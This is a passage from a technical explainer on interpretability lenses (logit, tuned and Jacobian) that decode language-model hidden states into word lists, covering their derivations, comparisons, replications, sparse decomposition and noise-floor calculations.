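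A network could rotate the state in every layer without losing information, and the output dictionary would then return nonsense at every layer except the last. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why this doesn't happen. Each layer adds to the state, so keeping the same coordinates is easy. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These reasons explain why the coordinates change slowly, but slow changes can still add up over 30 layers.

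According to the post, the lens shows only part of what a state contains. In one example, the text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it up to "say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low in the lens's word lists until the last layers. The model must have kept some record of it in a form that can't be decoded with the output dictionary.

In Llama 2 7B, the lens shows how a prediction develops at the second "to" in "go to the basketball court to play ball". The raw input vector decodes to "toast". The lens shows "hold" after 8 layers, "test" after 12, "exercise" after 16, and "ball" and "play" after 20. By layer 32 the list starts with "play", "shoot", "practice", "have" and "throw". *Inside LLaMA 2* (2023) describes the same pattern at other positions, with context shaping the lists much more strongly in the last ten or so layers.

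*Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b*, a post from July 2023, follows a single fact through the same model. At the end of "The capital of Germany is", the first layer gives "nt", which would complete "isn't". "Metropol" and "grad", which relate to cities in other languages, appear around layer 11. "Berlin" starts to appear at layer 19, and its probability rises from under 1% to 96% between layers 20 and 24. It then falls somewhat as other continuations, such as "the" or "one", become more likely.

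The post calls most layers interpretable, apart from a few early ones. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) reports fewer interpretable layers. When Llama 2 translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the lens showed no fitting word in the first half of the layers, then the English "flower", and only later the Chinese word. The gap may come partly from different standards for calling a layer interpretable. A reader who knows that the answer is Berlin can see how "Metropol" relates to it, but would struggle to guess the question from that word.

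Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top word was often the input token in more than half the layers.

They also found that the lens favours some words regardless of the text. They compared the probability that the lens gives each token, averaged over many texts, with the probability that the final layer gives it. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. Each bit is a factor of two, so the lens gave the tokens that the model predicts 16 to 32 times too little probability, averaged on a log scale. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. The lens's bias is large enough that the favoured words will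 appear near the top of a word list whatever the state contains.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues saw two likely causes. The layers that the logit lens skips add a nonzero vector on average, so skipping them leaves out a constant offset. The way the states vary also drifts from layer to layer, often with a sharp change at the end, so earlier states don't fit the final layer's coordinates.

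The tuned lens corrects both, the first with $b_\ell$ and the second with $M_\ell$. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues chose the pair that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,\text{lens}_\ell(h))\big], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p_t \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

where $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's actual prediction. The *KL divergence* $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if the two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. Training starts from the identity, leaves the model itself unchanged, and takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total.

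Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens and had far less bias. A map trained for one layer usually worked only slightly worse in neighbouring layers, which suggests that the dictionary vectors change gradually with depth. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it.

The constant makes the tuned lens harder to use as a dictionary. Apart from the normalisation, it adds $\langle u_t, b_\ell\rangle$ to the score of token *t*, whatever the state is. This helps predict common words, but a word that reaches the top this way is not evidence about the state. One can drop the constant and keep only the rows of $W_U M_\ell$, but the matrix was trained to work with the constant.

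As a side effect, the training objective rewards the lens for showing the final prediction as early as possible, even if the state at that depth mostly contains something else.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced a lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens is based on how a change to a middle state would affect the output, and it isn't trained on predictions.

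Take the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer ℓ and position *t*, add a small vector δ, and let the model run on. The final states at position *t* and at every later position *t′* will change a little, while earlier positions stay the same, because attention only looks backwards. If δ is small enough, the change is close to linear:

$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

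The matrix of derivatives is the *Jacobian*. In Llama 2 7B it would have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the entry in row *i* and column *j* would give the rate at which number *i* of the final state changes with number *j* of the middle state. Every pair of positions in every text has its own Jacobian. The lens uses their average,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

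over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, drawn from material similar to the model's training data. The rows of $W_U J_\ell$ are the dictionary vectors.

The lens then multiplies the entire hidden state by $J_\ell$, although the derivation only covers small changes to that state. This extension is not guaranteed to work, so only tests can justify it.

Averaging across texts separates what a state could make the model output from what it makes the model output in one text. As an invented example, suppose a direction in the middle layers represents France. In a text about capitals, a push along it might raise the score of "Paris" by 2 and that of "France" by 0.5. In a text about drinks, it might raise "wine" by 2 and "France" again by 0.5. "France" comes second both times. Over ten such texts, each favouring a different word, "France" averages 0.5, while each of the other words averages 0.2. Averaging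 can therefore find the word that a direction promotes across contexts.

A single Jacobian can describe a model's behavior on one text very accurately. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, changed how gradients are computed and obtained matrices that almost exactly reproduce a model's prediction for a given input, in models up to Llama 3.3 70B. But each matrix is specific to its input, and a dictionary needs vectors that mean the same thing across texts.

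Including later positions matters. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, explains why using the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", where "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but may well appear soon. A lens that considers only the next word would tend to miss it. The reviewer points out that in Anthropic's tests, versions of the Jacobian lens limited to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured improvement comes from later positions.

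The computation is simple but requires many backward passes. Each pass, the same operation that computes gradients in training, gives one row of the Jacobian for all layers at once. Llama 2 7B would need 4,096 passes per text, or about 4 million for 1,000 texts. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten texts were enough to beat the other two lenses, and that more texts gave modest gains. For Llama 2 7B, ten texts would take about 41,000 passes.

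They also tried several changes to the method, which made little difference to the results overall. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model in most of their experiments, they used the second-to-last layer as the target because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the word lists. Holding the attention patterns fixed while computing the derivatives could strengthen the vectors' effect on the output.

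### Why the average Jacobian differs from a regression

An easier way to get a matrix would be to predict final states from middle states by regression, as Yom Din and colleagues did. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, work out when this gives the same answer. If the states follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in every direction) with covariance matrix Σ, and the final state is a smooth function *f* of the middle state, then

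$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the least-squares regression matrix. The proof uses integration by parts to move the derivative from *f* to the density of the states. For a Gaussian with mean μ, the derivative of the density is the density times $-\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$, which produces the covariance on the right.

Transformers don't meet these conditions, because their hidden states aren't Gaussian and the final state depends on other positions as well as on *h*. The dependence on other positions alone can make the regression slope very different from the Jacobian. Suppose the final state is a single number $y = h + c$, where *c* comes from another position and tends to be about twice *h*. Changing *h* by 1 while holding *c* fixed changes *y* by 1, so the Jacobian is 1. A regression over many texts gives a slope of about 3, because *c* usually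 rises with *h* and the slope therefore includes the effect of information stored at the other position.

The reviewer makes a related argument about later layers. A regression uses the current state to predict what the model will probably be processing at the end, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny change to the state, which leaves those computations mostly unchanged, so it stays closer to what the state contains now.

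The average Jacobian also has problems. Yan and colleagues measured the size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions and found that a small share of the pairs accounts for most of the total. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to a close neighbour, and some involve a few positions that affect, or are affected by, many others. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) criticises the plain average because it mixes positions where the model is doing very different things, and because some of the Jacobians are noisy or point to the wrong words.

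Yan and colleagues report that the lens recovers intermediate concepts significantly better when the average includes only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians. Gurnee and colleagues had tried excluding the first several tokens of each text, or positions followed by punctuation, without meaningful improvement. The two findings are compatible because neither of those filters selects positions by Jacobian size.

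### How the three lenses compare

Most of the comparisons come from Gurnee and colleagues' tests on Sonnet 4.5. They read 25 evenly spaced layers and number them by percentage of depth. They use prompts that require the model to work out a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and check whether each lens can find it.

In one example, the answer is "red" and the intermediate word is "Mars". The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% of the depth it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, which Gurnee and colleagues describe as skipping ahead to the output. The intermediate words sometimes still appear in the tuned lens's list, but lower down.

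They repeated the test on six sets of prompts covering multi-step questions, associations, translation, arithmetic, rhymes and typing errors. A word counted as found if it was among the top *k* words in any layer, and the final score combined the results for many values of *k*. The Jacobian lens came first on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step questions and associations and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing for associations and rhymes. In those two sets the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that shows the next token was of little use.

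The lenses rank differently at predicting the model's actual next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as its training would suggest, and the Jacobian lens is worst, behind even the logit lens in most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues don't consider this a defect, because they built the lens to show intermediate steps. That is reasonable, but it means that the Jacobian lens does best on tests of what its developers designed it for, using prompts they put together. However, its vectors had a larger effect on the output than those of the other lenses when Gurnee and colleagues removed them from the state or swapped them.

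The scoring probably understates the difference in the middle layers because a hit in any layer counts. As the reviewer notes, an intermediate word is often still present in late layers, where the logit lens works well.

In the first third of the network, no two lenses agree on their top words. But the tuned lens's vectors there have a cosine of about 0.9 with the logit lens's, and the two lenses gave nearly the same readings once Gurnee and colleagues removed the tuned lens's constant. The tuned lens's better predictions in these layers therefore come from the constant and not from the state.

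In the first third of the layers, the Jacobian lens's vectors are almost perpendicular to those of the other two lenses. Between about 38% and 58% of the depth, their cosine with the logit lens's vectors rises to around 0.7, but the top words still rarely match. At a cosine of 0.7, about half of a vector's squared length comes from directions perpendicular to the other vector, which is enough to change the word list. From 62% of the depth onwards, these two lenses' word lists become more alike, and in the last few layers all three lenses agree.

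Gurnee and colleagues still recommend the logit lens, which captures much of the same content. It needs no fitting, so it is a sensible first step for a model like Llama 2 7B, as long as one doesn't rely on it in the lower half of the layers.

### Which layers the Jacobian lens can read

In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gives meaningful word lists from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Below that range, the scores across the vocabulary look like random noise, with no words clearly standing out, and the top word at one position has little to do with the top words nearby. Within the range, the same word often stays at the top across several positions. Beyond 92%, the lists switch to the word the model is about to produce.

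If the same fractions applied to Llama 2 7B, its readable range would be roughly layers 12 to 29. They may not apply, because the transition was more gradual in some of the models that Gurnee and colleagues examined. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the lens to study uncertainty in language models, avoids the edges of the readable range by reading every model at two-thirds of its depth.

Gurnee and colleagues do not establish why the early layers are unreadable. These layers may contain no words that the model could go on to say, or they may contain such words but the lens fails to read them.

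Some evidence suggests that the noise in the early layers comes from the lens. In the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, the lens's vectors collapse into a small part of the available space, which makes words hard to tell apart. Yan and colleagues estimated two kinds of error in the lens for Qwen3-8B, one from treating the later layers as linear and the other from states that aren't Gaussian. Both were largest in the early layers and shrank towards the end. Errors that large could make the lens produce noise whatever the state contained.

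Gurnee and colleagues also found evidence of a real change in the model. They ended sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of the input vectors of two country names. In the early layers, the state moved smoothly from one country to the other as they changed the proportions. From about 38% of the model's depth, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. They measured this directly from the states, without the lens, so the lens can't have caused it.

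The layers before that change also contain information. The early states clearly contained the blend of the two countries, and Dooms and Wilhelm could often identify the current token using their tables of single-word states. It remains unclear whether early layers contain any other words, such as conclusions the model has drawn from the text.

### Reproductions on open models

Anthropic's models are closed, so independent checks have to use other models. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reproduces the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer concludes that the lens is useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but expects it to miss some concepts and produce many false positives.

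*JLence* implements the method from scratch for four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and runs on a Mac. Its Jacobians agreed to within about 1–2% with the changes produced by nudging a state. This confirms that the code computes the right quantity, but doesn't establish whether the resulting words are accurate.

Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Welcome to the J-Space*, announced a version of the lens for 12 open models, including Llama, on the website Neuronpedia. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* offers ready-made matrices for models with up to 122 billion parameters, and a variant that changes the rules for passing gradients backwards. Anyone can use these to test the lens on their own prompts without fitting it first.

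In *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, a self-described beginner compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on the small and medium versions of GPT-2, measuring how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The logit lens did better in all 11 layers of the small model and in 22 of 23 in the medium one.

This result alone is not surprising, because the Jacobian lens also did worst at predicting the next token in Anthropic's tests. The replication's other test is stronger evidence against the lens. Predicting tokens one to five places ahead should suit a lens that averages over later positions, but the Jacobian lens did worse there too. In the small model the gap was 8 to 9 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which corresponds to a probability several thousand times lower.

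Increasing the number of texts in the replication from 30 to 150 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the typical rank of the correct token in the early layers from 8,320 to 408, possibly because of massive activations at those positions. The logit lens still did better, with ranks mostly in the single or low double digits.

GPT-2 is a difficult test for a new lens because it is one of the models on which the logit lens works best. Neither test looked for intermediate words, which the Jacobian lens is mainly meant to find. The failure is therefore a reason to doubt that the Jacobian lens helps with small, old models, but it is weak evidence about larger ones.

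The replication also shows that a rank can be misleading. When its author kept only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$, the Jacobian lens had the better rank in 7 of 11 layers. But its top words were commas, spaces and other filler, and only nine different ones appeared across 60 prompts. Common tokens are often the correct answer, so a lens can score well by always showing them.

### Words that produce a state and words that a state promotes

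A vector from a single-word run shows what state a word produces, while a lens vector shows what change to a state would make the model more likely to say the word. The input and output dictionaries differ in the same way, and in Llama 2 7B their vectors for the same word are almost unrelated.

The two dictionaries can disagree in the middle layers. Suppose, for example, reading "red" sets two numbers in the state to 1. The first makes the model more likely to output "red", and the second only marks the word as an adjective. A single-word run gives "red" the vector (1, 1), which becomes (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length one, while a lens gives it (1, 0). A state of (0, 1), which any adjective could produce, then scores 0.71 for "red" with the single-word dictionary and 0 with the lens dictionary.

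Measurements on Sonnet 4.5 suggest that much of what a concept adds to a state is of this second kind. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the state just before the model answered the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They then approximated the remainder with a combination of 16 Jacobian lens vectors, which accounted for a median of only 6–7% of its variance.

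Averaging the states that come just *before* a word brings the two approaches closer together. Gurnee and colleagues did this for about 12,700 words and called the method the *template lens*. They had Claude write short passages that lead up to each word without using it, averaged the states at the end of the passages, subtracted the overall mean, and multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix. Under the Gaussian assumption above, this should give roughly the same vectors as the Jacobian lens. In practice it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

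In the sample prompt, a match with "red" at the position of "ball" would mean something different in each dictionary. In the single-word dictionary, it would mean that the state resembles the one the model computes when given "red" alone. In the Jacobian lens dictionary, it would mean that the state makes the model more likely to output "red", either immediately or later in the text. If the state encodes the colour without making that output more likely, only the single-word dictionary may show it.

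## Turning a hidden state into a list of words

Whether a dictionary's vectors come from single-word runs or a lens, one still has to choose which words to list for a given hidden state and what strength to give each. Most of the readings so far ranked all the words by score and took the highest-scoring ones. The alternative, *sparse decomposition*, is to look for a few words whose vectors add up to something close to the state. The two methods can give different lists for the same state because the vectors of different words overlap.

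### Ranking all the words

Scale every dictionary vector to length one, and write $c_{tu}$ for the cosine between the vectors of words *t* and *u*. Then add a remainder *r*, for whatever the dictionary doesn't describe, to the weighted sum from the first section:

$$h = \sum_u a_u v_u + r$$

Taking the inner product with $v_t$ gives the score of word *t*:

$$s_t = \langle v_t, h\rangle = a_t + \sum_{u\neq t} a_u\,c_{tu} + \langle v_t, r\rangle$$

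A word's score is therefore its own strength, plus every other word's strength times its overlap with that word, plus whatever the remainder contributes.

In the output dictionary of Llama 2 7B, for example, adding the length-one vectors for "red", "green" and "big" gives a vector in which each word has strength 1. But "red" and "green" each score about 1.25, and "big" only 1.08, because the two colours overlap more with each other than with "big". If "big" overlaps equally with both colours, these scores imply a cosine of 0.21 between the colours and 0.04 between "big" and each colour. Applying softmax to just these three scores would give the colours a combined probability of 70% instead of two thirds.

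As the first section showed, overlap can also give a score to a word that isn't in the sum. If "blue" overlaps with the other words just as "red" does, it scores 0.21 + 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.46, although its strength is zero. The full vocabulary contains many colour words, and overlap can raise several of them in the ranking this way, as may have happened with the pronouns in the sample prompt.

In a lens dictionary, some of the overlap comes from the model's later layers. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) splits the average Jacobian into separate channels. Channel *i* takes a direction $p_i$ in the middle layer, turns it into a direction $q_i$ in the final layer, and multiplies its length by a factor $\sigma_i$. If $u_t$ is the word's row in the output dictionary, its lens vector before rescaling is

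$$v_t = \sum_i \sigma_i\,\langle q_i, u_t\rangle\, p_i$$

The inner product of two such vectors weights each channel by the square of its factor, so a channel with three times the factor counts nine times as much. If a few channels are much stronger than the rest, the vectors of unrelated words cluster along those channels. This would fit the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, where the lens vectors collapse into a small part of the space.

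### Finding a few words that add up to the state

Sparse decomposition tries to separate a word's own strength from what it borrows. It looks for at most *k* words, with strengths of zero or more, that minimise

$$\Big\| h - \sum_{t} a_t v_t \Big\|^2$$

Strengths can't be negative because the list is meant to show which words a state contains, and "minus red" has no clear meaning there. Trying every combination is impossible, since there are about $10^{87}$ ways to choose 25 words out of 32,000. Practical methods choose one word at a time:

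1. Score every word against the residual, the part of the state still to explain. At the start, this is the whole state.
2. Add the word with the highest score to the list.
3. Refit the strengths of all the words on the list together, keeping them at zero or above.
4. Subtract the resulting sum from the state to get the new residual.
5. Repeat until a stopping rule applies.

With the four words above and their inferred cosines, "red" and "green" tie for the first pick, and the example uses "red".

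| Words chosen, with strengths | Scores of the other words against the residual |
|---|---|
| None | red 1.25, green 1.25, big 1.08, blue 0.46 |
| red 1.25 | big 1.03, green 0.99, blue 0.20 |
| red 1.21, big 1.03 | green 0.95, blue 0.16 |
| red 1.00, big 1.00, green 1.00 | blue 0.00 |

"Big" overtakes "green" once "red" is on the list, and the score of "blue" falls to zero. Without the refits, "red" would keep the 1.25 it got in the first step, part of which belongs to "green", until a later step picked "red" again and reduced it.

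The version without refits is called *matching pursuit*. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds it into a sparse autoencoder and argues that choosing directions one at a time handles overlapping vectors better than choosing them all at once. It also proves that the residual shrinks at every step, because subtracting a length-one vector scaled by its score $s$ reduces the residual's squared length by $s^2$.

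With the Jacobian lens, Gurnee and colleagues use *gradient pursuit*, which saves computation by replacing the exact refit with a step in the direction that improves the fit fastest. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had already applied this algorithm to the internal states of language models. It kept the directions a sparse autoencoder had learned but discarded the part of the network that estimates their strengths, calling that part a weak method for the task.

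### Why the decomposition isn't unique

An overcomplete dictionary allows many decompositions of the same state. In the two-number example from the first section, "red" was (1, 0), "ball" was (0, 1) and "big" was (0.6, 0.8). The state (0.6, 0.8) could be "big" alone, 0.6 of "red" plus 0.8 of "ball", or a mixture such as 0.5 of "big", 0.3 of "red" and 0.4 of "ball". A sparse method picks "big" because it uses only one word. If the model had added "red" and "ball", this answer would be wrong even though it fits the state exactly.

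In Llama 2 7B, 32,000 strengths must match only 4,096 numbers. If the dictionary spans the whole space and strengths can be negative, this leaves 27,904 degrees of freedom. Pursuit would then eventually fit any state perfectly, even one made of random numbers, so a good fit with many words is not evidence that the words are right.

A standard result guarantees that pursuit with exact refits recovers any exact sum of fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 words, provided no two dictionary vectors have a cosine larger than μ in absolute value. With μ = 0.21 the guarantee covers only two words, so the example above succeeded without it. Real dictionaries contain much closer pairs, such as "ball" and "Ball", which make the guarantee practically useless. When two vectors are that close, pursuit tends to give nearly all the strength to whichever scores slightly higher, so a small change in the state can replace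 one word with the other.

A ranking shows "ball" and "Ball" as separate entries, even though both may reflect a single vector. A decomposition gives a shorter, less repetitive list, but it may leave out words that match the state well.

A better search algorithm can't make up for a bad dictionary. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reviews controlled experiments in which a stronger algorithm, FISTA, failed to recover the true features from the directions a sparse autoencoder had learned. In other work it cites, more careful inference improved some test results on Pythia-160M. But on Gemma-2-2B, autoencoders built on matching pursuit reconstructed the states better than ordinary ones and were worse at detecting known properties from a few of their directions. A smaller residual is therefore a poor measure of a word list's accuracy.

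### Which scores are no better than chance

To judge a word's score, one needs to know how high an unrelated word could score. One can estimate this level, the *noise floor*, from the number of dimensions.

The 1/64 given earlier as the typical size of a chance cosine is a standard deviation. If we rotate the coordinates so that a word's vector lies along the first axis, its cosine with a random vector of length 1 is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the random vector's 4,096 coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/4,096. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the mean is zero and the standard deviation is the square root of 1/4,096, which is 1/64. The cosines closely follow a bell curve.

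Now compare a state with *N* unrelated words in *d* dimensions. The expected number of cosines above *F* or below −*F* is

$$N\left[1 - \text{erf}\!\left(F\sqrt{d/2}\right)\right]$$

where erf, the error function, gives the share of a bell curve that lies within a given distance of its centre. One can put the noise floor at the value of *F* where this number falls to one. Half of these chance results are negative, so on average half a word per state still crosses the floor on the positive side.

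A first estimate for Llama 2 7B set *N* to 4,096 and arrived at a floor of about 0.06. But 4,096 is the number of dimensions, and the right value for *N* is the number of words one compares. Recomputing the floor gives:

| Words compared | Noise floor |
|---|---|
| 28, the different tokens in the sample prompt | 0.033 |
| 528, the first middle dictionary | 0.049 |
| 4,096, the original estimate | 0.057 |
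| 32,000, the full vocabulary | 0.065 |

The floor rises slowly as the number of words grows because the tail of a bell curve falls off fast. Having over a thousand times as many words only doubles the floor. Models with fewer dimensions have a higher floor. Qwen 3.5-4B, with 2,560 dimensions and about 248,000 tokens, would have a floor of 0.09.

Judged by eye, words decoded from Llama 2 7B with its built-in dictionaries stop making sense at scores below about 0.07. This is close to the calculated 0.065, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because these scores aren't true cosines and deciding when a word stops making sense takes some judgement.

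The floor is also lenient. It allows an average of half a false word per state, so a random state would have at least one word above it about 39% of the time. Lowering this risk to 5% requires a threshold of 0.073 for the full vocabulary. Reading all 33 states at all 37 positions of the sample prompt involves 39 million comparisons, which raises the floor to 0.087. That is somewhat too strict, because neighbouring layers have similar states and their errors aren't independent. The input words at "like" and "ball", with amplitudes of 0.15 to 0.2, would pass any of these thresholds.

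Real word vectors overlap more than random ones, which is a more serious problem. Guha's boundary of 0.0645 for Llama 2 7B's input dictionary is about twice the 0.031 that random vectors would give. If the scores of unrelated words in the middle layers varied that widely, the floor for the full vocabulary would be closer to 0.13, and an amplitude of 0.15 would be much less convincing.

Measuring the floor is safer than calculating it. Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims* measured it for a method that detects categories, such as animals, from the signs of single coordinates. For each category, the paper searched for the coordinate that best separated 50 example words from the rest of the vocabulary, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. It then repeated the search with 100 sets of randomly chosen words. Because the search picks the best of thousands of coordinates, even the random sets scored well, with the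 top 1% reaching at least 0.64 to 0.69, depending on the model. The weakest real category scored between 0.70 and 0.76, which is much closer to this floor than to 0.5.

One can apply the same approach to a word dictionary by randomly rotating all its vectors together and seeing how highly the rotated "words" score. The rotation keeps the angles between the vectors but destroys their relation to the model. Gurnee and colleagues used a rotated dictionary as a control when they looked for attention heads that pass on lens vectors.

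### How many words a state can hold

The noise floor suggests an upper limit on the number of readable words. If a state of length one consists of *N* perpendicular word vectors, each with strength *A*, then $N A^2 = 1$. Setting *A* to the noise floor of 0.07, estimated by eye, gives an *N* of about 200.

This calculation assumes that the state contains only words from one dictionary, that all of them are equally strong, and that their vectors don't overlap. Some overlap is unavoidable in an overcomplete dictionary, but if the overlaps are small and random, the formula for $s_t$ implies that the other words together shift a word's score by only about 1/64. The floor already includes this chance variation.

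Overlaps are worse when most of them have the same sign. In Llama 2 7B's input dictionary, 81% of word pairs have a positive inner product. If 200 words, each with a strength of 0.07, overlapped with the rest of the vocabulary by an average of 0.01, they would add 0.14 to every word's score, twice the strength of the words present. Subtracting the mean vector removes much of this effect.

The limit also depends on the dictionary, because it describes how many words a person can decode with that dictionary. For the same state, it would be about 240 words with the full vocabulary, which has a floor of 0.065, and over 400 with the 528-word dictionary. The model may still use words below the floor, and a later layer can strengthen them until they become readable.

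Gurnee and colleagues measured how many lens vectors Sonnet 4.5's states contain. They decomposed states into more and more lens vectors and compared each improvement in the fit with the improvement from an equally large set of random directions. The number at which lens vectors stopped improving the fit more than random directions was close to zero in the first third of the layers. In the readable middle layers, it levelled off at a median of about 25, though it varied considerably between contexts. At that number, the lens vectors explained at most 10% more of the states' variance than the random directions.

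The comparison with random directions is essential because choosing from a large dictionary produces a decent fit by chance. In a space with Llama 2 7B's dimensions, the best 25 of 32,000 random directions would account for about 7% of a random state's squared length, and the best 16 for about 5%. The previous section mentioned that 16 lens vectors explained a median of 6–7% of a concept's vector, which is hard to interpret without such a baseline. Anthropic hasn't published Sonnet 4.5's width, but if it is wider than Llama 2 7B, the chance figures would be lower.

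Random directions control for the size of the dictionary but not for the fact that hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. If the random directions are spread evenly, any dictionary that leans towards the high-variance directions will fit better, even if its words are attached to the wrong vectors. A fairer control would draw random vectors with the same pattern of variation as the states. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar covariance-matched baseline for a different measurement, to judge how many sparse autoencoder directions line up with a few lens vectors. Even a perfect control of this type would not show whether the model uses the words.

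The figure of 200 is a theoretical limit for Llama 2 7B, while the figure of 25 was measured on another model, so the two are compatible. If an extra 10% of variance is spread evenly over 25 vectors, each accounts for 0.4%, which is a strength of about 0.06. In Llama 2 7B, this would be right at the noise floor for the full vocabulary. Many of the 25 may therefore be hard to pick out individually, even if the group as a whole does better than chance.

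Twenty-five vectors can represent fewer than 25 ideas. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and counted a word as present if it ranked among the lens's top 25 in at least one readable layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any given comma, and one or two in a single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly all 80 were present once the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't reached yet. The lens seems to represent a category by listing its members, so a long list can stand for a single idea.

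The model can also hold some kinds of content together more easily than others, so a single figure can't describe its capacity. Gurnee and colleagues asked it to copy a sentence while thinking about two things. When words for one concept were near the top of the lens's list, words for a second concept were there too 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if the two were independent. For a concept and the answer to an arithmetic problem, the overlap was 9%, compared with an expected 29%.

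The part of the state that the words don't explain can matter more than the words. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) split states into a sum of up to 25 lens vectors and a remainder, then exchanged each part between two conditions of an experiment. At the position it studied, the word list included "but", "incorrectly" and "instead". Exchanging the full states lowered the model's acceptance rate in the task from 46.7% to zero, and exchanging only the remainder had the same effect. The result was the same when random directions replaced the lens directions. This is one position in one task, but the word list there would have misled a reader about what drove the model's decision.

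### Settings that change the list

Rescaling the hidden state multiplies every word's score by the same factor, so the order stays the same. Scale still matters when comparing scores across layers, because hidden states usually have larger norms in deeper layers, so the same cosine gives a larger inner product.

Rescaling the dictionary vectors can change the order of the words. Suppose "red" has a vector of length 1 and a cosine of 0.10 with the state, while "the" has a vector of length 2 and a cosine of 0.06. The inner product ranks "the" first, 0.12 to 0.10, but the cosine ranks "red" first. The inner product is better for predicting the model's output, since the model uses it to compute that output, while the cosine is better for comparing scores with a noise floor.

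Softmax keeps the order of the scores but can greatly exaggerate or flatten the differences between them. Two cosines of 0.15 and 0.05 become nearly equal probabilities, with a ratio of 1.1. Multiplying both cosines by 64 first raises the ratio to about 600. The percentages in a lens's output therefore aren't the strengths of words in a sum.

One can also compare a state with a word's vector by counting how many entries match in sign, ignoring their sizes. This keeps a few huge entries, such as the massive activations in Llama 2 7B, from dominating the result, but it loses information. For vectors with 4,096 entries that follow a bell curve, a cosine of 0.15 is 9.6 standard deviations above chance, while the corresponding sign count is only 6.1 above. Nalagatla replaced every entry in the final states of four models with +1 or −1 before applying the output dictionary. The model's own prediction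 stayed among the top five words in 60% to 93% of prompts, but came first in only 38% to 63%. When only the signs of the 800 largest entries were used, it came first in 52% to 74%. The signs therefore contain much of the information, and the sizes help identify which signs are reliable. These results are for the final layer and may not apply to the middle ones.

A smaller vocabulary lowers the noise floor but omits some words that a state may contain. If the dictionary in the colour example lacked "green", the best fit to the same state would give "red" a strength of 1.17, "big" 1.03 and "blue" 0.17. "Blue" would be on the list only because "green" was missing. Most of the vector for "green" would end up in the residual, so a large residual can indicate missing words. A larger vocabulary reduces this problem but adds near-duplicates, which fill the top ranks.

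A list of the 25 top-scoring words always has 25 entries, even for a state of random numbers, while a list with a minimum score can be empty. A decomposition requires choosing *k*, the number of words, and Gurnee and colleagues call their usual maximum of 25 somewhat arbitrary. A fixed *k* makes lists comparable in length but adds extra words for states that contain few. The alternative is to stop when the best remaining score falls to the noise floor. That floor shrinks in proportion to the residual's length, so once the chosen words account for 10% of the state's squared length, a floor of 0.065 becomes 0.062.

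## Why pronouns and near-synonyms are confused

At the position of "like" in the sample prompt, the single-word dictionary scores "I" highly, but it scores "We", "my" and "it" about the same. At "ball", the words "I", "red" and "ball" rank near the top, but the other pronouns rank close to them, which makes the list hard to read.

The extra pronouns can't come from earlier words in the prompt, because "my" appears after the first "ball", and "We" and "It" open later sentences. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so none of these words can have affected the state at either position. Something else must be raising their scores.

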